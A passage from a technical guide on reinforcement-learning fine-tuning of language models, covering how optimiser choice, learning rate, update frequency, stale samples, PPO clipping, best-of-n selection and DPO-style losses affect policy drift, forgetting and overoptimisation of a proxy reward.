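Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that momentum helps less in reinforcement learning because old gradients become outdated as the policy changes. They found a cosine similarity of −0.007 between the accumulated momentum and the next gradient, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning. But sampling noise could produce nearly the same result. If noise were as large as Li, Quan and colleagues estimated for their mathematics model, batches of 512 responses would give an expected cosine similarity of at most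 about 0.03, even if the exact gradient never changed.

SGD also changed far fewer parameters than AdamW. In Qwen3-8B, about 0.01% of parameters moved by more than 10⁻⁵ under SGD, compared with about 9% under AdamW. Neither this count nor accuracy measures how far the policy drifted. A small change to a sensitive parameter can alter the policy more than large changes to others.

Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a unit. It makes all the singular values of the momentum matrix roughly equal, so the update moves about equally far in each of that matrix's main directions. Like Adam, it discards the gradient's overall scale. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) compared it with AdamW in GRPO training on mathematics problems, with three seeds and a separate learning-rate sweep for each optimiser. The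 two optimisers reached similar accuracy at their best learning rates. On the MATH-500 benchmark, for example, Qwen3-1.7B scored 77.8% with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon.

At the same learning rate, AdamW generally drifted further than Muon, as measured by forward KL, usually defined as KL(π0 || π). The researchers had scaled Muon's updates to about the same size as AdamW's, so updates of similar size produced different amounts of drift. Muon's best learning rate was two to four times higher than AdamW's, so comparing them at one shared rate would make Muon look less prone to drift when it might only be learning more slowly. Forward KL was more closely associated with forgetting than either the learning rate or the accumulated size of the parameter changes.

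*When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also shows why each optimiser needs its own sweep. In one comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, Muon at a high learning rate learned earlier, but a well-tuned AdamW run did almost as well on average over training.

Some developers now drop momentum. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes using Muon without momentum for most of the policy's weights, so that each update depends only on the current batch. It presents this as a practical choice for stability and memory, but includes no controlled comparison of optimisers.

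None of these experiments isolates momentum's effect on drift. An experiment that did would vary momentum, adjust the learning rate to keep the effective step size the same, hold everything else fixed, and measure drift throughout. For now, predictions about how momentum affects drift rest on the calculations in the two previous sections.

### Running a learning-rate sweep

The sweep below can distinguish a faster run from a worse curve. It needs a gold reward model or human judges.

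1. **Choose learning rates about a factor of three apart**, such as 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. For a first guess, Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* suggests 10⁻⁵, within a range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and a penalty weight of 0.05. It cites no experiments for these values and advises adjusting them by looking at reward curves, which cannot reveal overoptimisation if the reward is a learned proxy.
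2. **Keep everything else the same**, including the initial policy, proxy, batch size, number of updates per batch, optimiser settings and penalty weight. A constant learning rate makes the runs easier to compare.
3. **Give every run the same cumulative step size.** For ηT = 0.003, the four rates above need 10,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 300 updates. The slowest run uses 33 times as many responses as the fastest. If that costs too much, stop it early and compare the runs only over the range of drift that they all reached.
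4. **Save checkpoints at equal fractions of ηT**, and measure drift, held-out proxy reward and gold reward at each one.
5. **Repeat each rate with at least three random seeds.** If gold reward at a given drift has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds, a difference between two rates must exceed about 0.23 to be significant at the 5% level with three seeds each. With ten seeds each, 0.09 is enough.
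6. **Compare gold reward at equal drift, then at equal proxy reward**, interpolating between checkpoints.

The second comparison in step 6 helps to explain any difference in the first. Suppose that at a drift of 5 nats, the gold reward is 0.8 with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but only 0.6 with 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the higher rate has worsened the reward–drift curve. If both runs have a gold reward of 0.8 when their proxy rewards reach 1.5, but the higher-rate run has drifted 7 nats by then instead of 5, the extra 2 nats have raised neither reward. Sampling noise is a likely cause of this extra drift.

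| Effect of the higher learning rate | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same gold reward at equal drift and at equal proxy reward | It only speeds up the run | Use the higher rate and keep the same stopping drift |
| Less gold reward at equal drift, but the same at equal proxy reward | It adds drift that brings no reward | Lower the rate or increase the batch, and measure the stopping drift again |
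| Less gold reward at equal proxy reward | It favours the proxy's errors or causes damage that the proxy misses | Lower the rate |
| Proxy reward falls while drift grows | Training is unstable | Lower the rate and look for faults in the setup |

If two rates give similar results, the lower one is safer, because performance may drop abruptly just above the best rate. The sweep should also use the penalty weight planned for the final run, because the Pythia results suggest that the best learning rate can depend on that weight.

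## Choosing how often to collect samples and how many updates to take on them

"Update frequency" can refer to any of three settings: the number of responses the policy generates per iteration, the minibatch size, and the number of passes over each set of responses. A run that uses M responses in total, with minibatches of size B and E passes, makes

T = E × M / B

updates. The number of responses per iteration doesn't appear in this formula. It affects how old the responses are when the program trains on them, but not how many updates the run makes.

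The table changes one setting at a time in InstructGPT's run of 256,000 responses and keeps the learning rate the same.

| Change | Iterations | Updates per iteration | Updates in total | Drift under the exact-gradient law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 8 | 4,000 | 1× |
| 2,048 responses per iteration instead of 512 | 125 | 32 | 4,000 | 1× |
| Minibatches of 32 instead of 64 | 500 | 16 | 8,000 | 4× |
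| 4 passes instead of 1 | 500 | 32 | 16,000 | 16× |

The last column assumes SGD. Under Adam, when noise dominates the gradient, halving the minibatch only doubles the drift, because the average step along the true gradient gets shorter.

Extra passes over the same samples act much like a higher learning rate. If the policy changes little between passes, each response contributes nearly the same gradient in each of the E passes, so dividing the learning rate by E roughly cancels the effect. Hilton and colleagues make the same point about very small iterations, where several passes are redundant apart from their effect on the learning rate.

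Extra passes also repeat the noise. At a fixed cumulative step size, noise drift is inversely proportional to the number of distinct responses. In the earlier example, 10,000 updates with η = 0.001 and B = 10 gave 0.5 nats of signal drift and 0.5 of noise drift. With three passes, the same 10,000 updates use a third as many responses, and noise drift rises to 1.5 nats with no increase in the expected reward gain. The calculation predicts that extra passes worsen the reward–drift curve, while collecting more responses per iteration leaves it unchanged as long as the responses don't become too old.

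### How old responses distort the gradient

After the first update of an iteration, the current policy differs from the behaviour policy, which generated the responses. The program can correct for this by weighting each response by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy.

Reusing samples after the policy has changed can bias the gradient estimate unless the samples are reweighted. Suppose the behaviour policy, which collected the samples, gave responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and updates have since raised A's probability to 0.8. A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and one parameter controls the difference between their logits. The exact gradient of the expected reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Weighting A by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and B by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 gives an average gradient estimate of 0.16 with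 any baseline. Without the weights, the average is 0.10 with no baseline and 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5. A larger batch would reduce the noise in the estimate but not this bias.

Correct importance weights remove the bias but add noise as the policy moves. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted responses that would be about as informative as the weighted batch. If the log ratios are normally distributed and the KL between the behaviour policy and the current policy is δ nats, the effective sample size is the actual size multiplied by e^(−2δ). A batch of 512 responses then has an effective size of 502 at δ = 0.01, 69 at δ = 1 and 9 at δ = 2. For 200-token responses, 2 nats is only 0.01 nats per token.

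In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted rising gradient variance on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks. A few responses with very large weights dominated the updates. Their method lowers the learning rate as the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline designed for old responses. It kept training stable on data up to 128 steps old.

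PPO and GRPO usually apply a separate ratio to each token. These ratios vary much less than their product over a whole response. But a token's ratio doesn't account for changes in the probability of the preceding text, so the estimate is still somewhat biased.

### What clipping limits

In the example above, with a baseline of 0.5, PPO's clipping removes the whole gradient because A has a positive advantage and a ratio above 1.2, while B has a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.8. Both ratios had already reached those limits when A's probability was 0.6. Further updates on the same responses would change the policy only through the optimiser's remaining momentum.

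These limits move with the policy at each new iteration, so clipping does not cap total drift. If A's probability rises to 1.2 times its starting value in every iteration, it goes from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864, and the drift from the initial policy goes from 0 to 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30 nats. A token with an initial probability of one in a thousand can exceed 50% after 35 such iterations, and InstructGPT's run had 500 iterations. Even within an iteration, a single large update can carry a ratio well past 1.2 before clipping takes effect.

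When clipping is active, policy drift depends more on the number of iterations than on the number of updates. Extra updates on the same set of responses then move the policy little, but collecting responses more often lets the clipping limits move more often.

Clipping also biases the gradient. In one variant, the clipped ratio weights the gradient, so a clipped response still has some influence. *Off-Policy RL* (2025), a set of derivations, shows that adding a constant to every reward then changes the average gradient, although it should make no difference. A positive constant pushes the policy to imitate the old responses whose ratios exceeded the limit. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that clipping each response's ratio separately leaves a bias even when the number of responses per prompt grows without bound.

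### Separating the two uses of the old policy

PPO's ratio uses one old policy for two purposes. It corrects for who wrote the responses, which requires the behaviour policy, and it limits how fast the policy changes, which requires only some recent version. Hilton and colleagues call that recent version the proximal policy and separate the two in a decoupled objective, the average of

(π_prox / π_behav) × min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A), with ρ = π / π_prox.

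The factor in front corrects for the age of the data, and the clipped part limits how far the policy moves from the proximal policy. Without clipping, π_prox cancels, leaving the usual ratio π / π_behav.

They tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games, by storing experience for a fixed number of iterations before training on it. With the recent policy in both roles, the ratios were wrong and training became highly unstable even when the data was only slightly stale. With the behaviour policy in both roles, clipping slowed learning unnecessarily when the data was slightly stale, although the tighter limit helped when it was very old. The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data was about 8 iterations old. Each iteration made three passes over eight minibatches, so 8 iterations is about 190 updates.

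PPO-EWMA uses an exponentially weighted moving average of the policy's parameters as the proximal policy, because keeping a copy of the policy from every recent update would take too much memory. With a decay rate β_prox, the average age of the parameters in it is 1/(1 − β_prox) − 1 updates, which is 8 at the default β_prox of 0.889.

The moving average also makes it possible to change the batch size without changing how training behaves. If a developer divides both the minibatch and the number of samples per iteration by c, the other settings change as follows:

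- Divide Adam's learning rate by √c, or SGD's by c.
- Multiply the average age of the proximal policy by c, so that it covers the same number of samples.
- If the program normalises advantages, estimate their mean and variance from c times as many iterations.
- In Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO with separate phases for extra value-function training, multiply the number of policy iterations per phase by c.

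For c = 4, Adam's learning rate halves and β_prox rises from 0.889 to 0.970. The rules require small minibatches and a single pass.

Hilton and colleagues tested the rules with PPG by reducing the number of parallel copies of each game from 256 to one. The final normalised return differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches, and by 0.019 with the outlier Heist excluded. They could not explain the outlier, and adjusting Adam's decay rates did not remove it. The learning-rate adjustment mattered most. Leaving it out increased the gap by 0.709, compared with 0.224 for advantage normalisation and 0.041 for the proximal policy's age.

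At the default batch size, the moving average slightly improved performance on all eight games that the researchers had not used to tune it. It increased PPO's computation by 30%, not counting the computation needed to run the games.

These experiments measured game returns, not a language model's drift from an initial policy. The agents learned from scratch and trained on the true score, so overoptimisation against a learned proxy could not occur. The proximal policy also moves along with training, so like ordinary clipping it limits speed and not total drift. (Some KL penalties use a moving average as the reference policy in place of π0, which is a different use of averaging.)

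### Staleness in language-model training

Language models can take a long time to generate responses, so many systems generate and train at the same time on separate processors. In this setup, called asynchronous training, the policy keeps changing while an older version generates the next responses. Papers on these systems often count staleness in updates instead of iterations.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the number of updates, S, between refreshes of the behaviour policy. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They defined collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in reward. The table gives the number of updates before collapse, which was the same for both models.

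| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on Sη, the number of updates between refreshes (S) multiplied by the learning rate (η). Runs were stable up to Sη = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ and above. Further runs of the larger model at S = 32 stayed stable for about 1,400 updates at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the number of updates between refreshes therefore required roughly halving the learning rate.

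The paper's explanation is that the bias from old responses is at most proportional to the distance between the current and behaviour policies. That distance can grow with every update but returns to zero at each refresh, so its upper limit is proportional to Sη.

Every run that collapsed did so at a cumulative step size ηT of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the value of S. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, and a long period of rising reward doesn't prove that a run is stable. The timing is imprecise because the researchers could only record collapses at multiples of S. For example, the run with S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁶ could have failed anywhere in its first 32 updates. Most settings had only one random seed, although three seeds of the larger model at S = 32 gave identical results.

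The limit on Sη does not carry over to other setups. InstructGPT, which used a different algorithm, model and reward, made 8 updates per iteration at peak learning rates of at least 2.55 × 10⁻⁶. Its Sη was therefore at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, more than six times the level at which the Llama runs collapsed. Even among the GRPO runs, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model at S = 16 collapsed at twice the cumulative step size of the Llama models. Developers can still assume that S and η trade off against each other, but they need to run their own sweep to find the limit.

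Other studies also found that a little staleness does less harm than a lot. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing older responses slowed early progress. *GAC* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO got worse as staleness increased and collapsed at a staleness of 32. The paper's method, which controls the alignment of gradients, reached 53.7% average accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter model at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% for training on fresh responses.

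*DORA* (2026) argues that small, bounded staleness does almost no harm. Responses one policy version old had a pass rate of 55.6%, compared with 58.9% for fresh ones, but the gap disappeared when the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems take longer answers, which are more likely to still be in progress when the policy changes. The median stale response was 47% longer. This comparison shows that the stale responses were not worse, but not that their gradients were accurate. However, the asynchronous and synchronous runs ended with similar pass rates.

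If a program discards responses above some age, it will discard long responses more often because they tend to be older. This could also contribute to drift by gradually teaching the policy to write shorter responses.

The algorithm also affects how much staleness a run can tolerate. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes a method designed to train on old responses, which matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code with fewer samples. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* found that storing and reusing old responses could greatly reduce computation without losing accuracy. The form of the KL penalty matters too. Shah and colleagues found that the same two forms that were stable in their other experiments, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were stable in asynchronous runs, while asynchronous training without a penalty was unstable.

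### Gold reward against drift

The results so far come from tasks with checkable answers, so they show whether training works but not whether it overoptimises a learned reward. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on overoptimisation. The study followed the design of Gao and colleagues and used a gold reward model of 6.7 billion parameters to label pairs of Reddit summaries. The policy and proxy reward model each had 410 million parameters.

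In the main experiment, PPO generated N minibatches of 512 responses, then made one update on each minibatch before generating new ones. N ranged from 1 to 64. Every run made 256 updates on about 131,000 responses with the same learning-rate schedule and a KL penalty of 0.05, so the runs differed only in how old the responses were at each update.

Runs with larger N ended with lower gold win rates against human-written summaries, although N = 1 and N = 2 were similar. But when the researchers plotted win rate against drift, runs with every value of N fell on roughly the same curve. Training on older responses only slowed the policy's movement along that curve.

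Clipping probably explains part of the slowdown. With N = 64, the run had only four iterations, so the usual clipping range of 0.2 would limit the rise in a token's probability to a factor of about 1.2⁴, or 2.1, over the whole run, apart from overshooting. The slowdown also shows that ηT alone doesn't determine drift, since every run had the same ηT.

The runs that moved furthest also had the highest win rates, so the experiment mainly covers the rising part of the overoptimisation curve and provides little evidence about the fall after the peak. The researchers measured drift by the initial model's perplexity on the policy's summaries. The logarithm of perplexity depends on the policy's randomness as well as its KL from the initial model, so perplexity can understate drift when the policy becomes more predictable.

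In an asynchronous setup, Noukhovitch and colleagues made one, two or three updates on the same minibatch. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, more updates produced a higher win rate from the same number of responses. But at every model size, policies trained with more updates needed more drift to reach the same win rate. This worsening of the reward–drift curve matches the noise calculation, although overfitting to each minibatch could also cause it.

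The researchers also tried generating four responses per prompt and training on only the best and worst. This roughly doubled the reward difference within each pair, so they halved both the learning rate and the number of updates. Policies reached the same win rate in just over half the time, but they drifted further even though the cumulative step size, ηT, was only a quarter as large. ηT is therefore not a fair basis for comparing runs that select their training data differently.

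Some algorithms worked better with old responses than others. Online DPO, which generates two responses and trains the policy to favour the one with the higher proxy score, was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. PPO was the best method at N = 1, but both PPO and RLOO deteriorated quickly as N increased. With Online DPO, larger policies were also more robust to old responses. A larger reward model reduced overoptimisation but did not make training more robust to old responses.

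Asynchronous Online DPO matched synchronous training in both win rate and drift when the responses were only one update old. The researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, using GPT-4o as the judge. Both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. Training on responses one update old appears to be safe for runs like these.

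### Signs of too many updates

Hilton and colleagues advise starting with one pass over each batch of samples. The easiest warning to log is the fraction of ratios that clipping affects. If it is much above 10% with one pass, or 20% with several, they regard that as a sign that the learning rate is too high. If it is much below 1%, they suggest collecting more data per iteration or using an older proximal policy.

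These thresholds come from games and may be too lenient for language models. Many tokens are almost certain given the words before them, so their ratios stay close to 1 even when the probabilities of a few important tokens have changed a lot. Logging the upper percentiles of the ratio as well as the clipped fraction would reveal those tokens.

Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters* recommends one update per set of responses by default, or two to four for developers who want to experiment. For asynchronous training, it recommends using responses less than five steps old. It reports that training is usually stable when the KL between the policy that generated the responses and the current one stays below 0.01. The guide does not specify whether this threshold is per token or per response, which makes a large difference for long responses.

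Consecutive KL is only comparable between runs with the same number of updates per iteration, because more updates move the policy further in each iteration. A sudden jump within one run is more informative than a difference between runs.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios differ from 1 on the first minibatch of fresh responses | Generation and training software compute different probabilities | Reduce the mismatch before tuning anything else |
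| Clipped fraction well above 10% with one pass, or 20% with several | Updates are too long | Lower the learning rate |
| A few ratios become very large, or the effective sample size collapses | The current policy has moved too far from the behaviour policy | Make fewer updates per iteration, discard older responses or lower the learning rate |
| Consecutive KL jumps | One iteration changed the policy too much | Return to an earlier checkpoint and use fewer passes or a lower learning rate |
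| More drift at the same gold reward after adding passes | The program is repeating the noise or overfitting each batch | Return to one pass |

Small differences on the first minibatch are normal, because generation and training software rarely agree exactly. Logging the clipped fraction for each minibatch helps to distinguish a software mismatch, which appears from the first minibatch, from excessive updating, which makes the fraction rise towards the last.

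Developers can sometimes speed up training without using older responses. A program can start computing gradients for the responses that finish early and wait for the rest before it updates the policy. Thinking Machines offers this as streaming minibatch training, and *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a similar pipeline that substantially increased speed with comparable training results. Both train only on responses from the current policy.

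If a developer starts collecting responses more often, the policy will probably reach its peak gold reward after fewer updates. Stopping after the same number of updates as before would then be too late. The PPO results suggest that stopping at the same amount of drift should still work, provided the number of passes stays the same.

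## How best-of-n selection and training on fixed data compare

Best-of-n samples n responses per prompt and keeps the one the proxy reward model scores highest. Its only setting is n, so it has no learning rate, momentum or update count. For a given initial policy and proxy, changing n moves the result along a single curve of reward against drift. This makes best-of-n a useful baseline for reinforcement learning, whose settings may change the curve itself.

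### The drift of best-of-n

Suppose that every response to a prompt gets a different proxy score and that no response is likely to appear twice among the n samples. Let u be the share of the initial policy's responses that score below a given response. For one random response, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. The best of n responses has a u below t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ, so its u has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response with a given u by nuⁿ⁻¹. With n = 16, the top response becomes 16 times as likely, and the median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

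The drift is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses kept. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n,

drift = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The last two columns below assume that proxy scores under the initial policy are normally distributed with variance 1. The best possible gain is √(2 × drift), the limit from the exact-gradient calculation.

| n | Drift (nats) | Distance d | Proxy gain | Best possible gain at this drift |
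|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 4.28 | 4.47 |

In this example, best-of-n always achieves more than 90% of the possible gain. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that even best-of-4 significantly increased real raters' preference for the responses.

The formula does not depend on how good the proxy is. A proxy that assigned each response an arbitrary fixed number would produce the same drift without improving quality.

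### When the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n almost always returns the better one once n is large, so the drift cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16.

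The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the initial policy's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is within 0.002 nats of the true drift at n = 1,000. The formula fails for short or predictable answers, because the same response then appears several times in the sample. If the highest-scoring response has a probability of one in a thousand, the drift cannot exceed 6.9 nats, however large n is. Mroueh extends the upper bound to some cases where responses share a score, and shows that it is exact when there are infinitely many responses with distinct, continuously varying scores.

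For prompts with likely answers, Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate. It uses ε, the probability that the initial policy gives to the selected response:

(1 − ε)ⁿ [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε).

A developer averages this over many selected responses. When ε is tiny, it reduces to the usual formula, and in the example with two responses it gives about 0.69 at n = 16. The researchers conjecture, without proof, that its average is never below the true drift. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture.

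### Logarithmic and quadratic growth

Doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence, so increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats. With the roughly quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues measured without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning would require only 30% more updates for the same increase. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion responses per prompt with best-of-n, but only 41% more updates for a reinforcement learning run already at 10 nats. Too many updates can therefore take a policy well past the point where its true reward peaks, while setting n too high wastes computation.

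Because drift grows slowly with n, n also controls it precisely when drift is high but only roughly when it is low. Going from n = 1 to n = 2 adds 0.19 nats, and going from n = 2 to n = 3 adds 0.24. Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, consider this control too coarse and propose a softer selection rule.

A developer can estimate the expected gold reward for every n up to N from one large sample of N responses. If the responses are sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the chance that the i-th has the highest proxy score among n drawn at random without replacement is C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C counts combinations. With N = 4 and n = 2, these chances are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimate is the sum of the gold scores, each weighted by its response's chance. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind because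 it is less noisy than drawing a fresh sample for each n.

### Reinforcement learning needs more drift

Gao and colleagues found that PPO without a KL penalty needed far more drift than best-of-n, both to reach a given gold reward and to overoptimise. In other studies that Beirami and colleagues cite, best-of-n also often achieved a higher win rate than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at the same drift. The drift at which one method should stop therefore doesn't indicate when the other should.

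The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak. Best-of-n can thus give warning of problems with a proxy before training begins, although its gold reward may peak at a different proxy reward from PPO's.

Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward. A standard identity for KL divergence makes this precise. For each prompt, total drift is the sum of two parts:

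drift = KL between the two distributions of proxy scores + average KL among responses with the same score.

The second part is zero for best-of-n, because selection depends only on the score and so treats equally scored responses alike. Training can change their relative probabilities, for example by favouring one of two equally good phrasings. If a policy's scores initially follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and training shifts them up by 2, the first part is 2 nats. If the measured drift is 10 nats, the other 8 have not changed the proxy scores. They could still have changed the gold reward, but this can't be determined from the proxy scores.

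Sampling noise may cause some of this extra drift, since random parameter changes can alter the relative proportions of equally scored responses. The experiment did not test this, and noise is probably not the whole explanation, because the roughly quadratic growth suggests consistent movement. Errors in PPO's value function could cause consistent movement that does not increase reward. So could shared parameters, because an update that improves the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others. Repeating the PPO runs with larger batches would help separate these causes, since PPO should move closer to the best-of-n curve if noise is responsible.

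### Training on the policy's own samples

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both start from responses that the policy itself generates. Supervised fine-tuning usually trains on responses from elsewhere, which can make the policy drift further to reach the same result. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by how much of its earlier ability a model lost under each.

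One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The study trained dozens of models under different settings, including five learning rates for each method, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. As GRPO improved the new task, performance on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar accuracy on the new task, but performance on those benchmarks fell, most sharply in the mathematics experiment. A comparison using a robot-control model gave a similar result.

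The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites for the link between KL and forgetting comes from an image classifier much smaller than the language models. The researchers first trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. They tried 15 learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and, counting checkpoints, got about 500 policies per method. Forgetting followed a single curve against KL(π0 || π) on the digit task, whichever method had produced the policy. R² was 0.93 for KL in the other direction, but only 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the parameters had moved. In the language models, the R² for KL(π0 || π) was 0.71.

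These results suggest that the learning rate affects forgetting mainly through the drift it produces. They do not establish the same for overoptimisation, because the rewards were direct checks of success, not a learned proxy. Zhao and colleagues' later comparison of AdamW and Muon supports the finding on forgetting.

The relationship between drift and forgetting applies to training, and drift alone does not cause forgetting. Mroueh shows that KL(π0 || π) for best-of-n can be as high as n − 1 − ln n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16, but the model forgets nothing because best-of-n leaves its parameters unchanged.

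### Why a policy's own samples keep it close

Two equally successful policies can differ in drift. Suppose the initial policy gives a wrong response A with probability 0.6 and correct responses B and C with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Sampling until a correct response appears yields B 75% of the time and C 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the closest policy to the initial one that always succeeds. Its drift is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. Supervised training on a dataset whose answer is always C would also produce a policy that is always correct, but with a drift of 2.30 nats.

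They then prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent. The proof requires a reward of 0 or 1 and a mathematically convenient family of policies, and they note that neural networks generally do not belong to such a family. It also assumes that each round of training gets very close to the best policy for that round, which a single gradient step does not do. In the example, natural-gradient steps would keep B three times as likely as C. Ordinary gradient steps on separate logits raise B faster because it is already more likely. When the policy reaches 99% accuracy, B is about 24 times as likely as C, and the drift is 1.02 nats instead of the minimum of 0.86. The theorem therefore explains the tendency better than it predicts where a real run will end.

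Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training because it uses the policy's own samples and also lowers the probability of bad responses. Lai and colleagues, in work published at about the same time, attributed reduced forgetting to the second difference. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Responses from | Uses incorrect responses | Drift at similar accuracy |
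|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current policy | Yes | Small |
| 1–0 Reinforce, which imitates the policy's correct answers | The current policy | No | Small |
| SimPO | A fixed dataset | Yes | Large |
| Supervised fine-tuning | A fixed dataset | No | Large |

The source of the responses clearly mattered more than whether training included incorrect ones, at least on this task. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning on old responses, so it doesn't show how much their age weakens the effect.

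Supervised training can also keep a model close to its initial policy if the training data is close to that policy. A fresh model fine-tuned on an RL-trained model's outputs matched the RL-trained model's trade-off. In the digit experiment, supervised training on labels calculated to give perfect accuracy with the least KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's parameters. In a side result, Shenfeld and colleagues traced this in their runs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds small updates away. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are about 0.0001 apart, so an update of 10⁻⁶ disappears unless the program also keeps a more precise copy of the parameters. Training in a 32-bit format gave the same performance, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the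 parameters. If the parameters are stored only in bfloat16, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates may therefore change how the parameters move, even when the gradients are exact.

### Training on fixed preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods train on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They use the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty is the tilted policy, π(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β). Rearranging this gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π0(y)), plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. The policy thus defines its own implicit reward, and developers can train it with a reward model's loss. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, let

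Δ = ln(π(y₁)/π0(y₁)) − ln(π(y₂)/π0(y₂)).

DPO minimises −ln σ(βΔ). Of its two variants, IPO minimises (βΔ − 1)² and SLiC minimises max(0, 1 − βΔ). SLiC stops pushing the two responses apart once Δ reaches 1/β, and IPO pushes them back together if Δ exceeds 1/β. DPO never stops pushing them apart, but its push falls to about a quarter of its initial strength when Δ = 2/β. A smaller β allows the policy to move further, so researchers describe each value of β as a KL budget. This budget is not a hard limit, because the loss only constrains responses in the dataset.

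*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested all three losses on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each run made one pass over 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, or about 720 updates with batches of 128. The researchers tried seven values of β, saved four intermediate checkpoints and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

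Overoptimisation appeared with every loss. Win rates first rose with drift and then fell, and many runs did best after only a quarter of the data, or about 180 updates. The main text links this early peak to wide KL budgets, but a figure caption for the two smaller models links it to low ones. In either case, one full pass over the data can be too much training. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimisation. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves in further runs with Gemma 2 2B on a different dataset.

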